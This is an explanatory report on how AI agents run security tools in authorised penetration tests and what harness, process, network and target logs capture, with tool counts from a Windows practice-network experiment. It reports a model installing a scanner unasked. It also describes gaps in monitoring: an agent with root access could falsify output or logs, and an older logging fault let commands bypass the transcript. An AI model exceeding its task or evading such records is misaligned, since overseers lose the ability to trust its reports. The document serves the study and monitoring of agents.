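# Which standard tools autonomous AI agents use in intrusion tests, and what their traces show to monitors

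## How an agent runs security tools during a penetration test

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, within limits agreed with its owner, to find and report weaknesses so that the owner can fix them. Part of the demand comes from rules such as the payment-card industry's security standard and the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Hackers or Hallucinators?*). The same paper puts the price of one comprehensive test at 2,500 to 50,000 dollars, and skilled testers are scarce. Researchers have therefore tried to give the work to large language models. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, found 28 candidate systems from 2023 to 2025 alone.

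The agent mostly uses existing software. The model runs the network scanners, web clients and command shells that human testers use, reads their output, and decides what to run next.

### The loop

A language model produces only text. Software called a harness gives the model instructions and a list of tools, runs the actions that the model requests in its text, and returns the output. Each request is a tool call, and the ordinary program it starts is a utility. An agent is a language model running in this loop, choosing each action after receiving the result of the last one.

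A port scan shows the loop in its simplest form. In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) ran an agent in the Game of Active Directory, a practice network of five Windows servers with deliberate weaknesses. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers. The servers that hold the accounts and check logins are called domain controllers. One of the agent's first tasks was to scan the network's address range, except for three addresses, and list the reachable machines and their open ports. A port is a numbered address at which a program on a machine accepts connections. The stated reason for the task was that the agent had no passwords or account names yet, so it needed information about the network first.

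The harness passes this task to the model, which responds with a tool call for nmap, a widely used network scanner. The harness logs in to a Linux machine inside the laboratory and runs nmap, which tries ports on each address and lists the ones that respond. The harness then returns this output to the model. If the output shows a machine with open ports for logins, directory queries and file sharing, a combination typical of a domain controller, the model's next tool call requests account names from that machine. If only a web port were open, a web client would be the sensible next tool. In the experiment, the agent's written plan was also to scan first, then pick out the Windows machines and likely domain controllers, then list accounts on them.

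An agent chooses each step based on the last output, while an older automatic scanner works through a fixed list of checks, often thousands of them. Happe and Cito note that if a scanner finds a text file with account details in a shared folder, it reports the file but does not try the account anywhere else. An agent can go on to try the account on other systems.

Working harnesses add some organisation to the loop. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) provides one for other researchers to use, which has only 630 lines of Python and divides the work between a planner and an executor. The planner keeps a written list of tasks and picks the next one. The executor issues the commands for that task, reads the output, repairs commands that failed, and sends back a summary. The harness then discards the executor and its memory, but any changes its commands made to the machines remain. Repairs are routine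 because security tools are unpredictable and easy to call incorrectly, so a tool call in a record shows that the agent tried a program, not that the program worked.

The harness also limits the agent's choices. In the 2025 experiment, the instructions listed the permitted address range and the off-limits addresses, and prohibited guessing passwords against live logins and using OpenVAS, a large vulnerability scanner. In earlier trials, the model had installed OpenVAS unasked, upgrading a database in the process, and the scanner's library of known weaknesses would have taken hours to download. With OpenVAS banned, the model used nmap and its add-on vulnerability scripts, so nmap's share in that experiment may partly reflect the ban rather than the model's free preference.

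### The stages of a test, and the part that an assumed breach skips

Testers commonly divide the work into stages. During reconnaissance, they find out which machines exist, what software runs on them, and who has accounts. They then gain access by exploiting a flaw or logging in with credentials they have found. Next, they raise their privileges on the first machine and use it to reach others, which is called lateral movement. Finally, they collect the data or reach the level of control that the test set as its goal. Deng and colleagues describe the pattern as a broad search over possible entry points followed by in-depth pursuit of the promising ones. In practice, the stages repeat. When testers find a password on one server, for example, they return to reconnaissance with more entry points to try.

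Not every test covers all of this. Happe and Cito distinguish three kinds of assignment that matter for automation. A vulnerability scan looks for as many flaws as possible, often on a single system, and usually stops at detecting them. A red-team exercise targets a whole company, pursues one goal and tries to avoid being noticed by the defenders. It often starts from outside by deceiving staff. An assumed-breach test lies in between. The tester starts on a machine inside the target network, on the assumption that a determined attacker will eventually get that far, which leaves more of the limited time for what happens next. The usual goal is administrator control over the whole Windows domain.

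Assumed-breach tests suit agents because the harness needs only a machine to log in to and a target network, but they leave out the initial break-in. Happe and Cito say that Cochise does not attempt phishing, breaking in from outside through a software flaw, or physical access. It also does not model a human opponent who responds to the attack. Traces from such a test (a trace is the time-ordered record of an agent's actions and their results) will therefore contain many uses of utilities for Windows accounts and file shares, and they are poor evidence of how an agent would behave against a company's public website. Many other experiments use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester must find a hidden string on a practice system. When those exercises are web challenges, the traces are skewed towards web clients and scripts instead.

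### How ATT&CK labels what an attacker does

To compare intrusions, defenders need common names for the steps. The usual source is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, ATT&CK began in 2013 in a research project on using data recorded on a network's computers to detect intruders who had already got in. It only classifies behaviour, and does not include instructions for a tester's next step or a test environment.

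MITRE's catalogue has three levels: tactics, techniques and procedures. A tactic is the reason for an action. In Reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information for planning later operations; in Initial Access, the attacker tries to get into the network; and in Persistence, the attacker tries to keep a foothold there. A technique is a way of achieving a tactic's aim, and a procedure is a concrete instance of a technique. For example, the tactic Credential Access includes the technique Adversary-in-the-Middle, in which the attacker gets between two machines that are communicating.

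MITRE's catalogue changes between releases. Version 20, released in October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Papers from 2025 list 14 tactics, because MITRE did not split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment until April 2026 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Counts of Defense Evasion in older studies therefore don't correspond to any single tactic in the current list.

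The same program can also get different labels. A port scan from outside the network is labeled Active Scanning, under Reconnaissance, while the same scan from a machine inside the network is labeled Network Service Discovery, under Discovery. This is one reason Happe and Cito asked professional testers to label whole tasks instead of single commands, because a group of commands with a common goal shows intent that one command may not.

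### The utilities

The programs that agents start fall into a handful of families. Most of them have an everyday use as well.

| Family | What it does | Examples | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network scanners | Find live machines, open ports and the services behind them | nmap, netdiscover | Keeping an inventory, checking firewall settings |
| Web clients | Send requests to web servers and fetch the replies | curl, wget | Testing a web service, downloading files |
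| Windows file-share and directory clients | List and read shared folders, look up accounts and groups, try logins | smbclient, netexec, the Impacket suite | Moving files between Linux and Windows, managing accounts (smbclient above all; the other two serve mainly testers) |
| Password crackers | Guess the passwords behind captured hashes, the scrambled form in which systems store them | John the Ripper, hashcat | Auditing weak passwords, recovering lost ones |
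| Exploitation frameworks | Package known attacks and manage the connections that result | Metasploit | Little outside security work |
| General shell commands | Read, search and copy files, list running programs | ls, cat, grep | Constant |
| Interpreters | Run code, including code that the agent has just written | Python | Automation of every kind |

Peng and colleagues observe that many core penetration testing tools began in network defence or system maintenance. Administrators and intruders both run nmap, for example. A monitor can therefore infer little about intent from a program's name alone, except perhaps for exploitation frameworks and the more specialised Windows clients.

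The tool families differ in how much of their work reaches the target. Scanners, web clients and share clients send traffic that the target can record. A password cracker runs on the tester's own machine, against hashes the tester already has, and Happe and Cito point out that the target cannot detect it. With an interpreter, one program name may cover the work of several families, because a short Python script can send web requests, log in to a file share or test a list of ports. This overlap comes up most with web requests, because agents can send them through curl or their own code and, according to Peng and colleagues, plain requests are often the most common way agents interact with a target. Exploitation frameworks are awkward for many harnesses because they are designed for continuing interaction, while a simple harness starts a command, waits for it to finish and reads the result.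 The 2025 prototype cut off any command after ten minutes so that a program waiting for input could not stall the run.

Many of the experiments run on Kali Linux, which includes most of these programs. The Kali Linux project describes it as an open-source distribution based on Debian, a general-purpose version of Linux, with several hundred tools for penetration testing, computer forensics and related work. The project intends it for experienced testers. Kali saves an agent from having to install these tools, but it isn't required. Cochise can also run its commands on a standard Debian machine, and an agent with permission to install software can download what is missing.

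### Three ways a utility reaches the agent

Harnesses differ in how they offer these programs to the model, and the difference affects what an observer can later read.

The most common arrangement is a plain shell. The harness offers one tool that runs commands, and the model writes each command line itself. The model can therefore use any program on the machine, but it can also make syntax errors. Seven of the eight representative systems that Deng and colleagues compare work this way, including Cochise. Each tool call contains the text of the command, so a reader of the trace can see which utility the agent requested and with which settings.

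Alternatively, the harness can give the model a wrapper, a small piece of code made for one utility. The model fills in named fields, such as the target and the range of ports, and the wrapper builds the command. Deng and colleagues wrote wrappers for 38 security tools for their agent, PentestGPT v2. Each wrapper checks the inputs before anything runs and sorts the printed output into a fixed structure. The team added wrappers because they had attributed 26% of 200 unsuccessful runs of five earlier systems to a missing tool or incorrect syntax. Wrappers make tool use easier to count in a trace, since each call carries the name of a tool. But unless the model also has a shell, it can call only the utilities that have wrappers.

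The third route is a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic proposed for connecting models to outside tools. A wrapper usually ties the tool's code to the harness, whereas an MCP server offers a set of tools that any harness following the standard can use. The Model Context Protocol specification gives each tool a unique name and a description, which the model can use to decide when to call it. Peng and colleagues mention ready-made servers for penetration testing, such as MCP-Kali-Server. They also mention an agent, PTFusion, that puts reconnaissance tools and attack tools on separate servers so that each role can reach only its own tools.

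The Model Context Protocol (MCP) splits the record of an agent's work between the host and the servers. The host, the application that contains the model's side of the exchange, keeps the full conversation. According to the MCP documentation, a server is designed to receive only the information it needs and cannot read the rest, and it may run on the same computer or a remote one. The operator of a remote server could therefore log every nmap scan that passed through it and still not know what the agent was trying to achieve. Using MCP also doesn't guarantee that an agent is limited to specific tools, since a server can offer a general shell instead of a single scanner.

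A port scan with the same settings runs the same program and sends the same kind of traffic, whichever route the harness uses. The target receives the connection attempts but not the task, reason or tool call behind them. The person running the harness can read all of these, while a defender usually has only the traffic and the logs of the attacked machines. For both, the next questions are which utilities agents choose and what an observer can conclude from that choice.

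## What each record of an agent's actions captures and misses

When an agent runs a port scan, it can leave a record with the company that hosts the model, in the harness, in the operating system of the machine the agent works from, on the network, and at the target. Few people can read all five. Correct counts of the same activity can also differ by a factor of a hundred or more, because a harness log lists tool calls, an operating system's log lists program starts, and a web server's log lists requests.

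| Recording point | Fields it can hold | Who can read it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's log | Prompts, the model's text, requested tool calls, token counts, request identifiers | The provider | Whether a command ran, and any output that the harness did not send back |
| Harness log | The same exchange seen from the customer's side, plus commands, output and timing | Whoever runs the agent | Programs that a command started in turn, and effects that no program printed |
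| Operating system of the agent's machine | Program starts, arguments, user account, parent process, time | That machine's administrator | The task and the reason for it, and usually the output |
| Network | Addresses, ports, times, volumes, and contents if the traffic is unencrypted | The network's owner | Which program sent the traffic, and any work that stayed on one machine |
| Target | Requests received, logins tried, commands run on the target | The target's owner | Everything that happened before the traffic arrived |

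### The model provider's log

Many agents use a model that runs on the servers of a company such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. All prompts from the harness and all replies from the model pass through those servers, so a provider that stores them can read which scan the agent requested and why. The provider may also have reasoning text that the customer never receives. OpenAI, for instance, did not return the full reasoning of its o1 model. How long a provider keeps any of this depends on its terms.

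A model provider cannot confirm that a command ran. It sees the model's request to run the command, but it sees the result only if the harness includes that result in the next prompt. The harness can also block the request, or shorten the output before sending it back. If the planner and the executor use models from two companies, each company sees only part of the exchange.

An agent can also run without an outside provider. *Cyber-Agent-Flow*, by Acosta, Nazim and colleagues, describes a penetration-testing system built around a language model on their own hardware, partly to keep vulnerability data and network details away from outside companies. The system records prompts, responses, tool calls, command output, timing and the notes of the human analyst supervising the test. An investigator would have no provider to ask for records, so the operator's own log would be the only record of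 the model's prompts and responses.

Some tools run on the model provider's side, and the harness log of their use depends on what the provider reports back. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, a provider could run a remote MCP server's tools without the approval step that the tester had set up, until a change on 6 October 2026. Inspect now refuses remote MCP servers while an approval policy is active.

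### What Cochise writes down

Happe and Cito's reference harness, Cochise, shows how much detail a harness log can hold. It writes one file per run in JSON, a text format made of named fields. Each call to the model has an event name that identifies the part of the harness that made it. For example, `planner_task_selection` marks a call in which the planner picks the next task. The entry for each call contains the exact prompt, the raw completion (the text that the model returned) and separate counts of input, output, reasoning and cached tokens, the word fragments by which providers measure and bill model use.

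Commands have their own event names. A command's entry contains the exact string the harness passed to the bash shell, along with standard output (the program's results) and standard error (its warnings and failures). A reader can therefore see the settings of an nmap scan and the reply the agent received.

Happe and Cito describe an earlier version of the format in a replication report for their 2025 experiment. Each line of the file is one event with a timestamp. When the model requests tool calls, the response's text field is empty and a separate list contains one or more calls. The harness then writes another entry for each command it executes, so an executed command appears at least twice, once as a request and once as an action.

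The same command can appear more than once in the log of the 2025 experiment. After each task, the harness put the commands and their results into the planner's next prompt, which the log also stores. That prompt includes scenario instructions that name nmap, netexec, hashcat and John the Ripper, so a search of the whole file for "netexec" would return hits even in a run where the agent never started it. A usable count has to come only from the entries for executed commands.

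The replication report's analysis lists no separate reasoning tokens for o1 because the model's interface counted them as part of the completion, so a zero in the reasoning-token column doesn't mean the model did no reasoning.

In the 2026 version, the planner also attaches an ATT&CK label to each task, which makes runs easier to compare. The model under test assigns these labels, so a study that relies on them should have a person check a sample of them.

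The log's main gap is that it doesn't show whether an action worked. In one published replay from the 2025 experiment, the agent's first command was an nmap scan of every port on the network, which reached the harness's time limit. The log kept only the output up to that point. Any files that a stopped command had written stayed on the machine, but the log includes their contents only if a later command printed them. A background program can also have effects after the harness has written its log entry.

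Happe and Cito went beyond the log to answer these questions. They checked commands for errors by hand and asked professional penetration testers, who could repeat an attack or try a password on the live network, to review the runs. They also compared the accounts that the agent claimed to have compromised with the practice network's configuration file, a reference that an auditor of a real intrusion does not have.

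### Where the log sits, and what the replay tool does

Cochise and its logs are on one computer, and the agent's commands run on another, the Kali machine. The harness connects to the Kali machine over SSH, a standard protocol for encrypted remote logins, and the agent can run any command there.

Happe and Cito give two reasons for this arrangement. It prevents the agent from accidentally destroying its own configuration or logs, a risk when it runs destructive commands for hours. It also stops the agent from moving from a compromised target back to the harness. They argue from the design and do not report a test in which an agent tried to reach the log.

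The separation protects the record after the harness has written it, but it can't guarantee that the recorded output was accurate. In the 2025 set-up, the harness logged in to the Kali machine as root, the account with full control, so the agent could in principle have replaced a program there or changed a file that a later command read. The log would then accurately record misleading output. The separation also doesn't stop the people who run the experiment from editing the log, so outside auditors would need a copy that the experimenters can't change.

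The replay tool, `cochise-replay`, reads a finished log and displays the run again without executing any commands. Colours distinguish the planner's overall plan from the tasks it sends to the executor, and the commands appear beneath them. A researcher can see how the plan changed after each result. Other scripts summarise a set of runs by model, token use, cost and success.

The replay tool lets people who cannot run the experiment examine its evidence. The replication report estimates that the practice network and the Kali machine need at least 48 gigabytes of memory and about 190 gigabytes of disk space, but anyone can replay the published logs on an ordinary computer. Because a replay displays only what the harness recorded, readers cannot use it to check anything new about the target, such as whether a failed login locked an account.

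### Inspect logs

Inspect is a general framework for testing models, so its log format has to suit many kinds of tests, while Cochise's serves one harness. Inspect writes one log for each task in an evaluation. UK AISI's *Log Files* documentation lists the log's top-level contents as the run's status, the model and settings, the token totals, the results and a list of samples. A sample is one attempt at one test item, with its input, output and score. For agent runs, the most useful parts of the log are inside the samples, whose documented fields include messages and events.

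Inspect saves logs by default as binary `.eval` files, which are about an eighth the size of the equivalent JSON. It can also print any log as plain JSON for other programs to read. Part of the saving comes from storing repeated text only once. An agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model at each turn. If each turn adds one message, a log that stores every prompt in full will contain 5,050 messages after 100 turns (1 + 2 + … + 100), although the conversation has only 100. An analyst who counted commands in the full prompts would therefore overcount them, and one who opened the compact file without restoring the repeated text could miss some of the content.

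By default, Inspect keeps the raw request to the provider and the raw response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. For other calls, it records the conversation in its own structure rather than the exact data sent over the connection. Testers who need the raw data can turn on full logging, which takes more storage. Since version 0.3.277, released on 6 October 2026, Inspect has also recorded the provider's request identifiers when it doesn't keep the raw calls, so testers can ask the provider about a specific request.

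Inspect's functions for correcting scores and tags record the author and reason for each edit and keep the earlier values, so reviewers can trace corrections made this way. However, anyone with write access can also load a log, change it in code and save it over the original, so the edit history does not prove that the commands and outputs are unaltered. The documentation recommends Amazon's cloud storage as more permanent and secure than a local disk, but the operator still has to limit who can write there.

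UK AISI released at least eleven versions of Inspect in October 2026, and several changed what the logs contain. Since 21 October, Inspect has also recorded calls to certain tools made by agents from other software through the agent bridge, the layer that connects them to Inspect. On 25 October, UK AISI fixed a fault that could change logged model inputs and outputs if an agent later edited a message. On 28 October, it fixed another that had let agent commands bypass the transcript. A command may therefore be missing from an older log because of the Inspect version, not because the agent didn't run it. Anyone comparing logs over time should note which version produced each one.

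### OpenTelemetry's conventions

A company that runs agents in its daily business is more likely to record their actions with its ordinary monitoring system than with a research log. OpenTelemetry, an open project, sets common formats for monitoring data. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. The project's conventions for generative AI name a span's fields so that different products can describe a model call or a tool call in the same way.

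Default settings matter for security because they determine what a trace records. The version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* published before the project moved the conventions recommends that a span for a tool call include the tool's name and, if available, an identifier for the call. The arguments and the result are optional fields that the operator has to turn on. Software that follows the conventions should also not record instructions, model inputs or model outputs by default, because they are often large and may contain sensitive information.

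For an agent with a plain shell, the default record could consist of 150 spans for a tool called "bash", each with a start time and a duration. It would show that the agent was active but would not distinguish a port scan from a directory listing. If the same agent used wrappers or MCP tools named after individual utilities, the default record would include names such as "nmap". Whether a defender can count utilities from the default record therefore depends on the harness design. Operators can also store the full content in a separate system and put a reference to it in the span, which allows stricter access rules for sensitive text.

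These conventions are still unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and that they had the status "Development" and no official release there as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry's own field list, *Gen AI*, confirms the move. Field names have also changed between releases. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the generative AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the provider. Software that already used version 1.36 or older should keep its old names unless the operator opts in to the new ones, so two products that both follow OpenTelemetry may label the same fact differently.

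Wang also points out that the spans appear only if someone has built the software to produce them, so a shared vocabulary alone does not make an agent's tool calls visible.

### Process auditing

The harness log and the OpenTelemetry record are both built from tool calls, while an operating system's process log records programs as they start, whoever or whatever started them.

The Audit system is the long-established way to record events on Linux. An administrator writes rules for which events the kernel, the core of the operating system, should report, and a background program called auditd saves the reports. A rule for program starts produces records with the program's path, arguments, working directory, user account, and the ID numbers of the process and its parent. Analysts can use the parent IDs to reconstruct process lineage, the chain of programs that started one another, which some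 detection rules also use. The Audit system also records which account first logged in, even if the user later switches to root.

eBPF is a newer route to similar information. It lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel, which checks them first and then runs them whenever a chosen event occurs. Security products such as Falco and Tetragon use it to report program starts, file access and network connections, often with the name of the container involved. (A container is an isolated environment that shares the machine's kernel.) eBPF is a mechanism and not a log format, so each product has its own fields.

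Linux has included the Audit system since 2004 and eBPF since 2014, and both are widely used. But an administrator has to configure them, and a machine without a rule to log program starts may have no record of an agent's commands.

Process records fill one of the largest gaps in a harness log. When the agent runs a script, the harness log records only the command string, while the process log lists every program the script starts. The process log also lists programs the harness never requested directly, such as a helper that nmap launches. It does not include the agent's task or reasoning, and it normally leaves out what a program printed. It also misses work that doesn't start a new program, such as a `cd` command, which bash carries out itself, or a web request sent by a Python function.

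As with Cochise, it matters where these records are stored. An agent with root access controls the local machine, including its logs, so administrators should send the records to a separate machine as events occur rather than collect them at the end of the run.

### The network and the target

A network sensor can record traffic without the cooperation of the agent's operator. The simplest record is a flow record, which contains the two addresses, the ports, the times and the amount of data. A full packet capture also contains the data itself, but encryption makes most of it unreadable. A port scan is easy to spot in either record because one machine tries many ports in a short time.

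A sensor's position determines which part of an agent's work it records. In the Cochise set-up, the harness connects to the model provider over the internet and to the Kali machine over SSH, and the Kali machine contacts the targets. A sensor between the Kali machine and the targets records the scan but not the harness's exchange with the model. A sensor on the harness's side records two encrypted connections and no details of the scan. Neither record includes the name of the program responsible, although a defender may be able to infer it from the traffic pattern.

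The target's own logs show what reached it. A web server usually records the sender's address, the time, the requested page, the response code and a label identifying the client program. It often does not record the body of a request, so 200 login attempts may appear as 200 requests for the same page, without the usernames or passwords tried. The client supplies its own label, so the label may not identify the program accurately.

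Windows servers can record successful and failed logins. They can also record program starts if the administrator has turned this on, but recording the command line requires a further setting. These records are most useful after an attacker has gained access, because they show commands that ran on the target itself. Before that, the target records only requests and connection attempts. An address in its logs may belong to an intermediate machine rather than the one where the agent works. Investigators of real intrusions often start with the target's records and have to work backwards.

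### Rules for counting tools

Researchers have no common standard for counting an agent's tools. The rules below follow from the gaps in the records, and a study that uses different rules can still be sound if it states them.

A count of tool use should start with the executed commands and split compound shell lines. An agent may write one line that scans a network, filters the output and saves a copy. The harness records one tool call, but the line starts several utilities. If the analyst counts only the first word of each line, filters such as grep almost disappear from the results. Loops should be noted separately, because a line that mentions curl once may run it fifty times. The study should say whether it counts each time a command names a program or each time a program starts.

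Similarly, the name of a wrapper such as `sudo`, which runs another program with higher privileges, or `timeout`, which stops another program after a set time, should not replace the name of the utility it starts. The same applies to a harness tool named "run_scan" that calls nmap. The analyst can record what the model requested and what ran in separate columns. The analyst should also group different names for the same utility. Netexec, for example, has the short name `nxc`, and Happe and Cito had to tell their models that Kali uses different names for the Impacket programs.

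Interpreters such as Python should have their own class, since a script can do the work of several tool families. Counting Python as a general shell command would hide this work, and assigning it to one family would require reading the script. Ready-made tools are an exception. Netexec and the Impacket suite are written in Python, so a process log may list them under the interpreter's name. The analyst should identify these tools from the arguments and count them as Windows clients, leaving the interpreter class for code the agent wrote.

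Some programs have their own command environment. In Metasploit's console, for example, an agent can enter dozens of commands while the process log shows only one program start. Acosta and colleagues found that their agent sometimes typed commands for one environment into another, such as a Metasploit command into the system shell. A count based on the text of the commands would then include a Metasploit action that never took place. Console commands therefore need a separate count that records which environment received each one.

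Failed and repeated commands should stay in the data, marked as failed or repeated. The agent in the same study sometimes repeated a network scan with unchanged settings although the earlier results were still valid. A defender would see the traffic from these repeats, but they do not show that the agent needed the scanner more often. The study covers a single run, so it does not show how common such repeats are.

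Finally, a study should report both the total number of calls to a tool and the share of runs in which the tool appears. If tool t starts c(t, r) times in run r, the total is the sum of c(t, r) over all runs, and the share is the number of runs in which c(t, r) is at least 1, divided by the total number of runs.

Total calls and share of runs can rank tools in opposite orders. Suppose an agent makes ten runs, starting hashcat 90 times in only one run and smbclient once in each of nine runs. Hashcat ranks first by total calls, 90 to 9, but smbclient ranks first by share of runs, 90% to 10%. A defender can use the total to estimate overall activity and the share of runs to estimate how likely the tool is to turn up in any one intrusion of that kind.

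The second figure matters more because runs differ in length. Happe and Cito recorded between 25 and 66 rounds of planning per run in six runs of about two hours each, all with the same pair of OpenAI models. If an analyst adds up the calls from all runs, the busiest run can count more than twice as much as the least busy one.

### One action, three counts

In this invented example, an agent checks 200 addresses on a practice website by writing a short Python script and starting it with a single tool call. The script sends one web request to each address. The harness log records 1 tool call, the process log records 2 program starts (the shell and Python), and the web server's log records 200 requests.

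In the harness count, the step looks as small as listing a folder. A researcher who ranked tools by name would record one use of Python and no use of a web client, and might conclude that the agent barely interacted with the website. The text of the script would correct this if the log contains it. But if the agent had saved the script to a file in an earlier call, the command that started it might show only a file name.

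The process count includes the shell, which the agent needs for almost every command, so the shell's presence doesn't show what this command was for. The count also doesn't show how many requests were sent, because Python sends them without starting another program. An eBPF sensor that also reports network connections could link the traffic to the Python process, but it might record fewer than 200 connections because one connection can carry many requests.

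The target's count of 200 requests correctly measures the load on the website, but not how many decisions the model made. The model made one decision, and a script sent the requests. The count also doesn't show whether they came from an agent, a human tester or an ordinary scanner.

Changing the method, but not the traffic, shows how unstable the other two counts are:

| Invented way of sending the 200 requests | Tool calls in the harness log | Program starts in the process log | Requests at the target |
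|---|---|---|---|
| One tool call starts a Python script | 1 | 2 | 200 |
| One tool call starts a shell loop that runs curl for each address | 1 | 201 | 200 |
| The agent makes a separate tool call to curl for each address | 200 | 400 | 200 |

The website received the same number of requests in each case, but the agent in the last row made 200 times as many tool calls as the one in the first. The two agents that made a single tool call started very different numbers of programs. A published count of an agent's "web activity" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where it was recorded, and counts from two studies are comparable only if they were recorded at the same point.

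## Tool counts from a controlled Windows network test

Happe and Cito's 2025 experiment was an assumed-breach test on a Windows network. They listed the agent's 15 most common tools, with the number of calls to each, the share of runs in which it appeared, and the share of its calls that were invalid.

### The test network and the six runs

The Game of Active Directory (GOAD) is a public practice network from the security company Orange Cyberdefense. Its five servers belong to three domains, which are groups of accounts and machines administered together. Each domain has a domain controller, and the network also contains web servers and Microsoft SQL databases. GOAD's weaknesses allow several routes of attack. Simulated users generate network activity at least every five minutes, because some attacks depend on intercepting a login in progress.

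Happe and Cito put a Kali machine on the same network. They gave the agent a list of possible usernames, of the kind a tester might gather from public sources, but no passwords for them. OpenAI's o1 was the planner and its GPT-4o was the executor, which had at most ten rounds of commands per task. Each run lasted about two hours.

The researchers stopped after six runs, when two in a row had produced no newly compromised account and no new lead, meaning a concrete weakness the agent had noted but not yet exploited. The agent compromised three accounts in each of two runs, two in another, and one in each of the other three. Some accounts were compromised in several runs, so the total was only five different accounts. On average, 6.5 leads were still open when time ran out. The tool counts therefore come mostly from the early part of an intrusion, when the agent looks for accounts and a first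 working password.

### The 15 most frequent tools

The agent used 72 command-line tools over the six runs. The table lists the 15 it called most. Several of them deal with Kerberos, Active Directory's login protocol, which issues encrypted tickets to users and services. Some Kerberos messages contain data encrypted with a key made from an account's password, so an attacker who obtains one can test password guesses against it later.

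| Tool | Function | Calls | Runs (of 6) | Invalid calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| netexec (also called nxc) | Tests logins and queries Windows services | 244 | 6 | 47% |
| smbclient | Lists and reads shared folders | 231 | 6 | 19% |
| cat | Displays files | 100 | 6 | 21% |
| echo | Writes short files | 79 | 6 | 0% |
| nmap | Scans the network | 46 | 6 | 17% |
| rpcclient | Queries Windows machines for accounts and shares | 45 | 4 | 36% |
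| impacket-GetUserSPNs | Requests Kerberos tickets for service accounts | 44 | 6 | 66% |
| John the Ripper | Cracks passwords | 40 | 6 | 60% |
| impacket-GetNPUsers | Finds accounts with a weak Kerberos setting | 37 | 5 | 49% |
| hashcat | Cracks passwords | 34 | 5 | 94% |
| impacket-mssqlclient | Connects to Microsoft SQL databases | 32 | 2 | 69% |
| impacket-smbexec | Runs commands on another Windows machine | 23 | 3 | 70% |
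| impacket-secretsdump | Extracts stored credentials | 21 | 4 | 10% |
| impacket-GetADUsers | Lists accounts in the directory | 17 | 4 | 53% |
| ls | Lists files | 17 | 4 | 12% |

The 15 tools total 1,010 calls. Netexec and smbclient account for 475 of them, or 47%. Adding rpcclient and the six Impacket programs brings the total for Windows clients to 694 calls, or 69%. Three shell commands, cat, echo and ls, make up another 19%. The two password crackers account for 7%, and nmap for less than 5%.

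These shares leave out the other 57 tools. The paper's averages of commands per planning round imply a total of about 1,270 commands across the six runs. If the tool counts and this total measure the same thing, the top 15 tools account for roughly four-fifths of the commands, and the other 57 for about 260, an average of fewer than five each.

The figure of 72 is probably a little high. The paper's tool list includes `sudo` and `#`, which begins a shell comment, and it lists nxc and netexec separately. These entries suggest that the count came from the first word of each command line. That would also explain why grep is on the list but not in the top 15.

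### Frequency and presence

Nmap accounts for under 5% of the calls in the table, yet it appeared in all six runs. An agent can scan a network a few times and then work from the results, but it queries network shares and tests logins again for each machine and account it finds. To judge whether to expect a scan, a defender should therefore look at the proportion of runs that used Nmap rather than its proportion of the calls.

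The agent called the SQL client 32 times, but in only two runs, an average of 16 calls per run. It called secretsdump fewer times, 21, but in twice as many runs.

Repeated attempts probably explain part of this difference. Happe and Cito found that the planner got stuck at least once in every run. They count it as stuck when it gives the executor the same task for an extended period, such as more than five times in a row. This commonly happened with attacks on the SQL server, passwords too strong to crack, and an encrypted password file that the agent tried to decode with its own programs. A tool can therefore have many calls because the agent kept failing at a task.

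The totals include about 334 commands from the busiest run and about 107 from the quietest, so the busiest run affects them about three times as much. The agent compromised one account in the busiest run and two in the quietest.

Six runs also give only a rough estimate of the share of runs in which a tool appears. If an agent uses a tool in a fraction p of all runs with this set-up, and the runs are independent, the chance that the tool appears in all six is p⁶. For p = 0.61, this is about 0.05, or one in twenty. Seven tools in the table appear in all six runs, but some of them could still be missing from a good share of further runs.

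The evidence is weaker still for the rarer tools. Only 42% of the 72 tools, about 30, appeared in two or more runs, so the other 42 or so appeared in just one. More runs would probably have added new tools. Happe and Cito stopped when runs no longer produced new accounts or leads, which doesn't mean they had seen every tool the agent would use.

### What the agent used the tools for

The professional testers who reviewed the runs assigned an ATT&CK technique to each of the planner's tasks, and Happe and Cito then merged the catalogue's sub-techniques into their parent techniques. The ten most frequent were:

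| Technique | What it covers | Tactic | Tasks | Runs (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute Force | Guessing or cracking passwords | Credential Access | 62 | 6 |
| Network Share Discovery | Finding shared folders | Discovery | 43 | 6 |
| Steal or Forge Kerberos Tickets | Obtaining or faking login tickets | Credential Access | 26 | 6 |
| Permission Groups Discovery | Finding out which accounts have which rights | Discovery | 19 | 5 |
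| Group Policy Discovery | Reading centrally managed settings | Discovery | 17 | 5 |
| Active Scanning | Probing machines for open services | Reconnaissance | 11 | 6 |
| Account Discovery | Listing accounts | Discovery | 9 | 4 |
| OS Credential Dumping | Extracting credentials stored on a machine | Credential Access | 8 | 3 |
| Exploitation of Remote Services | Attacking a flaw in a network service | Lateral Movement | 8 | 4 |
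| Unsecured Credentials | Finding passwords left in files | Credential Access | 6 | 3 |

Of these 209 labels, 102 belong to Credential Access and 88 to Discovery, together 91%. Only eight belong to Lateral Movement. This fits the runs, in which the agent found a few accounts and ran out of time before following up all its leads.

The labels also show that even a specialised Windows client can serve several purposes. Happe and Cito list netexec as an example tool for six of the ten techniques, from guessing passwords to extracting stored credentials. They list smbclient for three: finding shares, reading policy files and searching for passwords. A defender who saw only that an agent started netexec would have to read the command's arguments to tell what the agent was using it for.

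The most frequent label, Brute Force, covers both login attempts on live accounts and the cracking of captured hashes. The target can record only the login attempts. ATT&CK has separate sub-techniques for the two, but the published table combines them, so it doesn't show how many of the 62 tasks involved live logins.

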